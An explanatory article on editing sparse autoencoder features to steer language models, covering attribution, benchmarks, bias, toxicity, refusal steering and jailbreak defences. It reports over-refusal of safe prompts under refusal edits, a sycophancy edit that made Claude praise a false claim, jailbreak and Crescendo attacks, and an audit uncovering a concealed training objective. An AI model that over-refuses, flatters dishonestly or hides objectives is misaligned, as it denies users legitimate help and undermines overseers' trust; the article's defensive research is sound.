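An editor who already has one useful feature can also look for others whose directions are similar, which can turn up related concepts that the editor didn't think to put in a prompt. The nearest neighbours of the bridge feature include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are less similar, and those for tourist attractions in other parts of the world, such as the Isle of Skye, are less similar still.

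None of these methods measures what a feature does to the output. Attribution estimates this directly. Suppose a model is about to complete the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The right answer is Sacramento, and Claude 3 Sonnet's most likely wrong answer was Albany. If $\ell$ is the model's raw score for a token (its logit), the attribution of feature $i$ is

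$$A_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\big(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}}-\ell_{\text{Albany}}\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$ gives the rate at which the gap between the two scores changes with each coordinate of the activation. Its dot product with the feature direction gives the rate of change along that direction, and multiplying this by the feature's strength gives the feature's attribution, an estimate of its whole effect on the gap. If a feature has a strength of 4 and each unit widens the gap by 0.3, its attribution is 1.2, so setting the feature to zero should narrow the gap by about 1.2.

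A feature's attribution only estimates the effect of setting that feature to zero, because it is calculated as if the rest of the model responded linearly. Measuring the effects exactly means setting each feature to zero in turn and running the model again, which takes one run per active feature. A single backward pass (the calculation that computes gradients) gives the attributions of all the features at once.

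On the Kobe Bryant prompt, Templeton and colleagues compared features' activity and attribution with the effect of setting each feature to zero. The five features with the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which looks a lot like the chain of reasoning a person would use. Ranking features by activity alone would have missed most of this chain, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, California the 97th and Los Angeles the 162nd. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution.

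They also checked that the method wasn't just picking out anything related to basketball. When the prompt instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features, which are irrelevant to that question, did not.

Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". The method could find features broadly related to trivia or geography if a different wrong answer was used for comparison, and on some other prompts it found nothing interesting about the intermediate steps. But across their case studies, attribution correlated at 0.8 with the measured effect of setting features to zero, so it predicts the effect of that kind of edit reasonably well.

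### Why activity and effect come apart

A feature's label reflects the texts that activate it, which the encoder determines. An edit changes the model's activations along the feature's decoder vector, and its effect depends on how later layers process that change. The SAE's training does not force this effect to match the label.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example of the problem. Suppose two coordinates of an activation always have the same value in ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly in that text, but changing it alone does not affect the output.

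They also prove a more general result. Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be the model's output as a function of the activation, and let $\mathbf{x}_1$ be one of the activations that a researcher has observed. Now take a vector $\mathbf{z}$ at right angles to every difference between observed activations, and define a second function:

$$G(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{z}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_1)$$

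The extra term is zero on every observed activation, so $F$ and $G$ give identical outputs and researchers cannot distinguish them using any statistic computed from those observations. But if an edit adds a vector $\mathbf{u}$ that is not orthogonal to $\mathbf{z}$, the outputs differ by $\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}$, which can be arbitrarily large and either positive or negative. Correlations between a feature's activity and the model's behaviour therefore can't determine what an edit will do unless the edit stays within the observed range of variation.

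In practice, edits fall almost entirely outside that range. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose differences span at most ten dimensions out of thousands. The typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside those dimensions. Larger samples would cover more dimensions, but the two-coordinate example shows that the problem can persist with any amount of data.

Anyone who can edit a model's activations can normally compute its gradients too, and can use them instead of the label to predict what an edit will do. Guo and colleagues compared gradient predictions with those of a linear probe, which is a regression of the output on the feature's activity. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. They set single features to zero and recorded whether the correct answer became more or less likely.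 Among edits that had any effect, the gradient predictions got the direction right in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe predictions did so in only 17 to 35%.

The probe scored worse than chance partly because predictions of no change counted as wrong. It used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for the many features that were active only on earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over all the tokens fixed most of this problem but still tended to overstate the size of the effects.

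The gradient is also limited because it describes only small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered by about a feature's maximum observed activation, attribution still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that distance, the prediction was off by more than half for most of them. The Golden Gate Bridge clamp was larger still, at ten times the maximum. To learn what an edit that large does, the editor has to make it and read the output.

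### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes a low-compute way to identify in advance which features are worth editing. It distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the text the model writes.

Both of their scores start from a list of 20 tokens for each feature. To get the list, they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. This technique, the logit lens, shows which tokens the direction would promote if it skipped the remaining layers.

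The input score takes the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and gives the share of them that are on the list. For the output score, they boost the feature strongly while the model reads a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and look at the listed token that the model then ranks highest. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the score is the change that the edit causes in

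$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p$$

A feature scores near 1 if boosting it makes the model almost certain to produce one of the listed tokens. The rank matters little in practice because a token far down the ranking has a tiny probability.

For example, a Gemma feature that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Boosting it at moderate strengths had no clear effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a", and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. This makes sense for a system that predicts the next token, because "school" usually follows "primary". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it gave a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

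Few features have both high input scores and high output scores. In the two Gemma models, features in the first half of the layers were mostly input features, and those in the last third were mostly output features. Even the features that scored highly on both tended to promote words that go with the word they detect. For instance, boosting a feature for "contact" produced "lenses".

Features in the middle of the model scored low on both measures. But Templeton and colleagues edited Claude 3 Sonnet at its midpoint and got striking results, so a low output score probably doesn't mean that a feature has no effect. The score only detects effects that show up as specific tokens on the list. For example, a feature for flattery might change a whole answer without making any single word much more likely.

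To test the scores, Arad and colleagues steered with randomly sampled features and counted how many of the listed tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6. Dropping features with an output score below 0.01, which removed about 60% of them, raised the average by around 0.4, and a threshold of 0.9 brought it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Dropping features at random made no difference. Using later layers gave about 0.8, so the improvement from the output score doesn't come only from favouring those layers. However, the output score and the test both depend on the same 20 tokens, so the test was bound to favour the score to some extent.

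In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that separately describes what activates a feature and what boosting it promotes, then tests and revises both descriptions. The agent produced well-supported descriptions of both for 215 of 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. Only about 29% of these 215 features promoted the same thing that activated them. Another 64% promoted something different but related, and the researchers could not establish a connection for the remaining 7%.

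| What activates the feature | What boosting it promotes |
|---|---|
| Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Trucks | "load", "freight", "sleeper" |
| Currencies | "Somalia", "Iraqi", "Mexican" |
| The word "alone" | "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" |
| The word "progress" | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

Liu and colleagues count only the first of these as equivalent. The line between "same" and "related" is a judgement call, which they made with the help of a language model. Someone who boosted the tourism feature would probably be satisfied with Malibu, so the share of labels that would seriously mislead an editor is lower than 71%. But the public label for the "alone" feature is "Isolation and individualism", and an editor who relied on it would not expect the disgust.

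### Anthropic's bias study

The examples so far mostly concern single words. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested whether labels predict broader changes in behaviour. It took 29 features related to social bias or political ideology from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and added each one to the model's activations at a range of strengths. At every setting, the model answered a test of general knowledge (MMLU), a test of medical knowledge (PubMedQA), a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias (BBQ), and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

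The researchers tested edit strengths from −20 to 20 on the study's own scale. Edits between −5 and 5 did little damage to the knowledge scores, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The results below come from edits within this range.

Some edits did roughly what their labels suggest. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, while raising a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. The left-wing feature also cut anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero.

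Other results were harder to predict. The feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% over the same range. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although it isn't particularly active on texts about age. Anthropic suggests that the boosted model may have focused too much on gender, which the benchmark counted as bias. The label is also ambiguous, because boosting a feature that is active on discussions of bias could make a model either more or less biased.

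The immigration questions showed the clearest mismatch between label and effect. A feature specifically about immigration changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%, while the anti-abortion feature increased it by 21.6%. Anti-abortion and anti-immigration views often appear together in political writing, so the anti-abortion feature may have pushed the model towards a whole political outlook. Someone relying on the labels would have chosen the wrong feature to change answers on immigration, and would have changed those answers unintentionally when trying to change only the ones on abortion.

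Boosting a feature for political neutrality raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50% and anti-immigration answers by 24%. An edit toward neutrality can look like a shift to the right when the model starts out leaning left, because the neutral result on a two-option question is an even split.

Two other features gave the most promising results, one for neutrality and impartiality and one for presenting multiple perspectives. Boosting either tended to reduce bias on all nine dimensions of the benchmark. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, but the overall bias score by only about 3%. It did not reduce accuracy on the benchmark, while the neutrality feature may have reduced it slightly.

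The study covers only 29 features out of millions, and the researchers picked them for their labels. They estimated the model's answers from ten samples per question, so the smaller effects, such as the 3.9%, contain a lot of noise. They applied the edits to the model's processing of the question as well as the answer, so the model may have been responding to a different question from the one they asked. Prompts can also have side effects. When Anthropic used them to try to shift the same political answers, the unintended changes were of a similar size, although that comparison was small and preliminary.

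### AxBench and the replies

Anthropic did not compare feature edits with most other methods of steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did this on a large scale and concluded that even simple alternatives work better. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models, using labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. The benchmark's combined grade for each answer runs from 0 to 2. (Jørgensen and Hansen describe this study as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the best of 14 strengths separately for each concept.)

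Averaged over all four layers, prompting scored 0.89, a contrastive direction 0.24 and an SAE feature 0.17. Counting ties as half a win, prompting beat the SAE feature on 94.5% of concepts, while the contrastive direction beat it on only 58.7%. The best direction-based method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.54. Wu and colleagues introduced it in the same paper. It uses labelled examples to train a single direction for both detecting a concept and producing it.

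The researchers also tried to improve the SAEs' results by using the labelled examples to choose, for each concept, the feature that best detected it. The average detection score rose from 0.70 to 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Choosing features that were much better at detection therefore did not improve steering, as one would expect if a feature's activity and the effect of editing it are largely separate.

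Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weak performance, since automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Arad and colleagues attribute the weak performance to the choice of features. They reran the steering test on the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with an output score above a threshold.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B, earlier layer | Gemma-2-9B, later layer |
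|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Contrastive direction | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE feature, Wu and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE feature, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Filtering improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 in the earlier layer and 1.2 in the later one, compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered features. They report a nearly threefold improvement because they compare their filtered features with the original AxBench scores. Their unfiltered features already scored much higher than the original ones, which they attribute to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge.

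The filtered score also covers fewer concepts than the other scores in the table, and it is unclear how prompting would have scored on only the concepts that passed the filter. Filtering can identify concepts whose features won't work, but it doesn't provide better features for them.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They labeled a feature with a tag if the feature was active on a large enough share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. For each site, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. Their SAE edits that came close to LoRA used these labels.

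Their method also filtered features by output score, but removing that filter made only a modest difference. The features they chose purely by what activated them were good for steering. This surprised them, and it seems to contradict the evidence that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. One likely reason is that a feature active throughout posts about baseball represents a topic, and a text about baseball tends to continue with more about baseball. A feature active on one word is more likely to promote whatever comes after that word. They also kept only the strongest matches for common topics, so the result doesn't show that a typical label is reliable. Prompting also did better with the new labels, probably because they were simpler, and it stayed ahead of steering overall.

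Some of the disagreement may come from the grading. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge model gave a concept score of 0 to some answers that clearly contained the concept or something close to it. In a small trial, students tended to grade some aspects more generously than the model did, but there was no clear evidence that this favoured any method.

The output score has had mixed results since. Liu and colleagues compared it with a filter based on their agent's descriptions of both ends of each feature, using 500 AxBench pairs from one layer of the smaller Gemma model. Averaged over stricter and looser versions of each filter, features selected with the agent's descriptions scored 30.5% higher than those selected with the output score, but only 23.2% higher than the full set of features. The output score therefore did about 6% worse than no filter. Arad and colleagues had used the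 larger model, so the score may suit some models or layers better than others.

In the AxBench results as of October 2026, prompting fairly consistently performs best, well-chosen SAE features roughly match light fine-tuning, and features chosen by their automatic labels do far worse. Replies to AxBench have closed much of the gap for SAEs, but mostly for selected features and concepts. In a 2025 post cited by *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of controlled damage to the model and see its main value in research, where an edit can confirm or refute a label.

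Attribution may be a better basis for choosing features. Guo and colleagues used it to select up to ten features per task, then set them all to zero on new prompts. In every task and model, this changed the answers more than zeroing groups chosen by correlation or by a linear probe. It also beat a more sophisticated statistical method in three of the four models. But their tasks had short, known answers, which give the gradient a definite target. A request to write more warmly, or with less bias, has no single correct token to use as that target.

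## What are feature edits used for legitimately?

Researchers have used feature edits to change a model's topic and tone, reduce toxic language, strengthen refusals and look for behaviour that ordinary tests miss. The edits usually shift the model's behaviour in the intended direction, but it is less clear that they work better than a prompt or leave the rest of its behaviour intact. Most of the measurements below come from open-weight models with at most about nine billion parameters, so they may not apply to the largest models.

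### Topic, tone and style

The Golden Gate Bridge edit shows how much a single feature can dominate a conversation. According to Anthropic's announcement of the Claude 3 Sonnet work, the model normally answers a question about its physical form by saying that it is an AI and has none. With the bridge feature clamped to ten times its maximum, it answered that it was the bridge. It also brought up the bridge in reply to almost any other question, even when it was irrelevant, as one would expect from a clamp applied at every token.

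Other edits had subtler effects. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. They also activated a feature that responds to the names of functions that add numbers. When they did this on code that does no addition, the model behaved as if the code did add. An edit can therefore change which operation the model treats code as performing, as well as the subject it writes about.

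Feature edits can also change a model's tone. A user told Claude 3 Sonnet that they had invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". The unedited model corrected them. With a feature for sycophantic praise set to five times its maximum activation, the model congratulated the user extravagantly and didn't correct the false claim. The edit changed the answer's content as well as its tone, because the model couldn't praise the user for inventing the phrase and also tell them they hadn't.

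Templeton and colleagues also boosted a feature for internal conflict. When they asked the model to forget a word, it responded that it had, although the word was still in its input. With the feature boosted, it responded that it could not forget the word. This is the most useful of the demonstrations, since the edit made the model's answer more honest.

These are all individual examples without success rates. The larger studies described earlier measured control of topic and tone over many prompts, but only some edited SAE features. Soo and colleagues' FGAA and the work on switching a model's language edited them, while Xu and colleagues' sentiment edit and ReFT-r1 used other kinds of direction. Good results from steering in general are therefore only weak evidence that editing monosemantic features works.

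An ordinary SAE may have no good feature to edit for literary style. In *SCAR*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Shakespeare's original lines and modern translations of them. In the ordinary SAE, the feature that best separated the two was more active on the modern versions. In a second SAE, they used labels to train one unit to recognise Shakespearean style, and this unit was more active on the original lines. But they only tested whether the unit could detect this style, and did their steering experiments on toxicity.

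There is also little evidence on controlling several separate concepts at once. FGAA moves several features, but towards a single goal. The guided SAE from Härle and colleagues (2025) isolated its concepts better than an ordinary SAE, but editing a well-isolated unit might still work poorly. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) warn that steering with several features at once can degrade the text, and they used one feature at a time for their simplest edit.

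### Reducing toxic language

Goyal and colleagues tried to make two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, less abusive. They looked for SAE features that were active on profane and derogatory terms, and used the public labels to discard irrelevant ones. This left three to eight features per layer. They compared setting the features to zero with subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction. They tried subtracting it from every token, from every token of any text where the feature had been active, and only from the tokens where it was active.

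The test used 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations. Each model wrote 20 tokens per prompt, and an automatic classifier scored their toxicity. Setting the features to zero lowered the average score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers lowered it more in both models. Subtracting a feature from every token had a larger effect. For one feature in GPT-2, the two strongest of five settings brought toxicity close to zero, lower than any of the five other methods tested, one of which was a prompt. In Gemma, the same kind of edit lowered the score to 0.11.

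The GPT-2 result looks much worse once fluency is considered. Another model graded 250 continuations for coherence, and at the higher settings it rated almost all of GPT-2's text incoherent. Incoherent text contains few insults, so a toxicity score near zero is weak evidence that the edit is useful. The conditional edits, which leave some text unchanged, kept more of GPT-2's output at least partly coherent. Gemma's text stayed about as fluent as before at every setting, so its smaller reduction in toxicity is more encouraging. In one of the two Gemma layers, the most selective edit, which targets individual tokens, also reduced toxicity the most.

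Scores on seven standard tests of language ability remained stable in both models, even though GPT-2 had stopped writing coherent sentences. This can happen because those tests mostly require a model to choose between given answers, so a developer who checked only such tests would have missed the damage.

The results probably also overstate a little how well the method works. For the edits applied to every token, Goyal and colleagues tried the features one by one and reported the one that reduced toxicity most. Someone choosing a feature before seeing the results would expect a somewhat smaller reduction. They also found that a wider SAE made detoxification harder, because a general feature for toxicity had split into several narrower ones.

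SCAR avoids the search for a feature by creating one. Härle and colleagues trained an SAE on activations from Llama 3 8B with an extra term in its loss:

$$L = \frac{|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}|^2}{|\mathbf{x}|^2} + \text{CE}\big(\text{sigmoid}(h_0),\,y\big)$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error, divided by the squared length of the activation. In the second term, $h_0$ is the value of one chosen unit before any threshold, and $y$ is a label between 0 and 1 for how toxic the text is. The cross-entropy, CE, is small when the unit's value predicts the label. Every token gets the label of its whole text, so "the" sometimes counts as toxic, but these errors average out over many texts. To steer the model, the researchers multiply $h_0$ by a factor. A negative factor pushes the activation away from toxicity when $h_0$ is positive.

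One prompt began with a remark about the stupidity of the American government. The unedited model continued with the Iranian president calling Americans stupid. The edited model instead had him warn that the White House would have made a big mistake. The edit kept the topic and speaker but removed the insult, which is roughly what it should do.

Toxicity fell by about 15% on average, and by up to 30% for the most toxic prompts. Härle and colleagues put the reduction from earlier methods at about 5%. Scores on eight benchmarks barely changed. Steering with the ordinary SAE made the model produce nonsense. The same commercial tool, Perspective API, supplied the toxicity labels for training and scored the results, so the unit may have partly learned that tool's quirks. The percentages are not comparable with the reductions from Goyal and colleagues, who used a different classifier and scale.

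### Strengthening refusals

One safety use of feature edits is to make a model refuse more often. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* tried this in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. The researchers clamped one refusal feature to a constant value throughout each conversation. They tested two values, a lower one meant as a compromise and a higher one meant to maximise safety.

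The tests used two sets of prompts, WildGuard and XSTest. WildGuard includes harmful requests disguised as something innocent, and safe prompts written in a similar style. XSTest includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The tests also included Crescendo, an attack that leads a model towards harmful content over several turns.

| Test | No edit | Lower setting | Higher setting |
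|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

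The edit raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts by 32 percentage points at the lower setting and 38 at the higher one, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts by 35 and 62 points. Without the edit, the model refused unsafe prompts 52 points more often than safe ones. That gap fell to 50 points at the lower setting and 28 at the higher one. The edit made the model refuse more often in general, without making it better at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones.

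The other losses are harder to explain. At the higher setting, the model's mathematics score fell by 47 points, and its general knowledge score fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. Refusals do not account for these losses, since the researchers found none in the model's benchmark answers. The losses also were not concentrated in sensitive subjects.

To test whether refusal itself caused the drop in benchmark scores, the researchers boosted a feature for Western philosophy. The model began to discuss philosophy whatever the prompt, and in some cases its scores fell further than with the refusal feature. In one answer, it credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, a comic that first appeared about 30 years after his death. So the damage seems to come from this kind of edit rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

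A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80%, and refusals of safe ones from 3% to 12%, while scores fell from 68% to 59% on general knowledge and from 79% to 61% on mathematics. The study also reports that refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 8% to 60.65%. It gives the same figure for the lower mathematics score, rounded to 61% here, so one of the two may be a copying error.

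The experiments used a small SAE with about 25,000 features, and a larger one might offer a cleaner refusal feature. A constant clamp also acts just as strongly on an arithmetic problem about apples as on a request for malware. Work from 2026 has tried to be more selective about which features to edit or when to edit them.

### Choosing features more carefully

Feature edits can be used to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) describes one such defence, CC-Delta. It compares the features active on a harmful request with those active on the same words inside a jailbreak, and selects the ones that shift consistently over many examples. The edit then moves those features back towards their values for the plain request, which the model is more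 likely to refuse. It often has to change tens or hundreds of features to have a substantial effect. The paper suggests that earlier edits did poorly because they changed only a handful and relied too much on labels.

CC-Delta edits only selected features, but it adds the same amount to them at every token except special formatting tokens. The whole edit therefore reduces to one fixed vector that a developer can calculate in advance. Running the SAE at each token took 13 to 29 times as long as adding this vector. However, the edit also applies to harmless requests.

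The researchers tested four models on several hundred harmful requests in twelve kinds of jailbreak. Two automatic graders scored how harmful the answers were, and the safety score is 100 minus the average harm score. For each model, the table gives the setting that improved safety the most without lowering any of the other three measures by more than 10 points. The instruction-following score comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions.

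| Model | Safety | Instruction-following | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +9.4 | −9.4 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +14.3 | −9.1 | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.5 | −6.8 | −0.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +17.1 | −7.4 | −0.6 | −7.7 |

These models lost much less general knowledge than Phi-3 Mini, but they also gained much less safety and became clearly worse at following instructions. Assogba and colleagues found that safety and instruction-following traded off almost linearly across their settings. One plausible reason is that a jailbreak is a set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely is harder to jailbreak.

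Without a limit on losses, CC-Delta reached safety scores of about 99 in all four models, but fluency fell to between 0 and 20 out of 100. As with the drop in GPT-2's toxicity, the high safety scores were largely due to the models no longer producing readable answers.

Under the same 10-point limit, a contrastive direction improved safety by 4.0 points in Qwen and not at all in Llama, far less than CC-Delta did. In Gemma-2-9B the two methods were nearly tied, at 13.9 and 14.3. Careful feature selection seems to matter a lot. When the researchers removed both the word-by-word comparison and the statistical filter but still used SAE features, Llama scored high on safety but very low on usefulness.

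The selected features are difficult to interpret. In Llama, the top-ranked one concerned freedom of speech, which makes some sense, but others seemed to be about musicians or drinks, and one had no recognisable pattern. All of the top 25 were weaker when the request was inside a jailbreak, so the edit mostly restores something the jailbreak had suppressed. Nobody would have found this set by reading labels, which fits the weak link between labels and effects. Using features that are this hard to interpret also removes much of the appeal of monosemantic features, because the developer can't say what the edit changes.

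### Editing only some tokens

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) determines at every token whether to edit at all. It uses a learned codebook of 800 recurring activation patterns, which the researchers call concepts, instead of an SAE. It assigns each token to the single nearest concept, whereas an SAE describes a token as a sum of many features.

To decide which concepts are harmful, the method counts how often each one appears in harmful responses. Suppose a concept appears in $N$ training responses, of which $H$ are harmful, and the overall share of harmful responses is $r$. For a concept that is more common than average in harmful responses, the score is

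$$s = \frac{p-r}{1-r}, \qquad p = \frac{H+10r}{N+10}$$

The added tens keep rare concepts from getting extreme scores. If $r = 0.3$ and a concept appears in 40 responses, 32 of them harmful, then $p = 0.7$ and $s$ is about 0.57. A concept that appears only once, in a harmful response, gets 0.09. The score measures an association, so a concept can have a high score without causing harm.

If a token's concept has a positive score, TRACE edits the activation using the difference between that concept's average activation and the average for the nearest benign concept. A higher score means a larger edit. TRACE rotates the activation instead of adding to it, which keeps its length unchanged and avoids the distortion that a large addition causes by lengthening it. For example, if the activation and the target direction are 80 degrees apart, an edit of one quarter turns the activation by 20 degrees.

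Garg and colleagues tested three models on prompts from two safety collections, WildGuard and S-Eval. The compliance rate below is the share of harmful requests that the model answers with harmful content. It starts high because they measured it only on prompts that had originally drawn a harmful response. They measured refusals separately, on prompts that the model had originally answered safely, often by refusing.

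| Model and prompts | Compliance, no edit | Compliance, TRACE | Refusals, no edit | Refusals, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 87.3% | 30.6% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 63.4% | 6.2% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard | 85.4% | 59.2% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, S-Eval | 76.6% | 11.0% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 84.1% | 43.5% | 23.3% | 23.4% |
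| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 79.5% | 24.9% | 50.2% | 51.4% |

Refusals on the safe prompts hardly changed. Adding a contrastive refusal direction everywhere brought compliance down to zero but made the models refuse between 93% and 100% of the safe prompts. For Qwen on WildGuard, TRACE edited about 63% of the tokens in harmful responses, but also 11% of those in safe responses, which needed no correction.

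The edits also left some harmful material in place. Concepts for simulated cyberattacks were still common after editing, which fits the remaining 31% compliance rate, even though concepts for refusing or redirecting a request appeared from the first quarter of the responses onwards.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that degraded text could explain part of the drop in compliance. In three of the six settings, the edited responses exceeded one of the researchers' own limits on repetition, the improbability of the text, the share of edited tokens and damage to safe responses. Depending on the setting, between 11 and 26 of 200 safe responses that had passed a basic quality check failed it after editing. The checks assess writing quality, so they don't show whether TRACE avoids the losses in knowledge and mathematics seen in Phi-3 Mini.

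TRACE records each edit, along with the concept it moved away from and the one it moved towards. A separate model labelled these concepts afterwards, and its labels were consistent for only 53% of those it examined. Of the 283 harmful Qwen responses that TRACE edited, 79 contained an edit from a concept labelled harmful to one labelled benign. For most responses, then, the record shows that an edit took place but not clearly what it did.

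### Testing a model before release

Developers can also edit features to test a model before they release it. In 2024, Anthropic suggested that the technique could serve as a "test set for safety", to find problems that remain after training has removed every visible sign of them. For example, a tester might boost features for secrecy or manipulation and read what the model writes, because ordinary prompts might never bring out the same behaviour.

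The results of these edits are hard to interpret. The flattery edit showed that Claude 3 Sonnet could produce fawning, untruthful praise, but Anthropic says this doesn't mean it will. An edit can also push a feature far above any level that real text produces. A worrying result is therefore a reason to look for a natural prompt that causes the same behaviour. Finding one would be much stronger evidence of a problem in ordinary use.

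A reassuring result is also limited evidence, because the dictionary doesn't contain all of the model's features. According to Anthropic, finding every feature with its 2024 methods would have taken far more computation than training the model. If boosting a feature has no effect, its label may also be wrong.

Garg and colleagues describe a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues in which learned features helped uncover an objective that a model had been trained to conceal. Features can be valuable in such an audit just by showing investigators where to look. Investigators can then edit a suspicious feature to test whether it affects the model's behaviour or merely accompanies it. Side effects matter less in audits than in the other uses, because no customer talks to the edited model.

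### What would make these edits practical?

For everyday use, an edit has to work better than a sentence in the prompt, which takes almost no effort to write. In the Phi-3 experiments, a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the conversation) instructed the model to consider safety before answering. This raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 58% to 70%, a much smaller increase than the edit produced. But it cut the success rate of Crescendo attacks to 29%, slightly lower than with the higher setting of the edit, and left knowledge and mathematics scores within about a point of the originals. Its main drawback was that refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose to 55%, more than with either setting of the edit.

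Assogba and colleagues also tested a short safety reminder in the prompt and an external filter, OpenAI's moderation service, which screens prompts before they reach the model. The table shows safety scores, with CC-Delta again limited to losses of 10 points.

| Model | No defence | Reminder in prompt | CC-Delta | External filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
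| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta beat the reminder by 3 to 7 points on three of the four models. The reminder lowered no score by more than about one point, and it slightly improved instruction-following in two models. The filter gave the highest safety score on every model without changing the model itself, but the comparison leaves out any harmless prompts it would wrongly block.

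The case for editing is stronger against an attacker who adapts. In one test, another model rewrote each jailbreak up to twenty times in response to the target's answers, which lowered the undefended safety scores to around 20. With losses limited to 10 points, CC-Delta raised the scores to between 25 and 36, but the filter still did better. With losses of up to 25 points allowed, CC-Delta reached between 63 and 68 on three of the models, well above the filter, but only 34 on Gemma-2-9B. Few developers would accept a loss of that size on every request to resist a rare attack.

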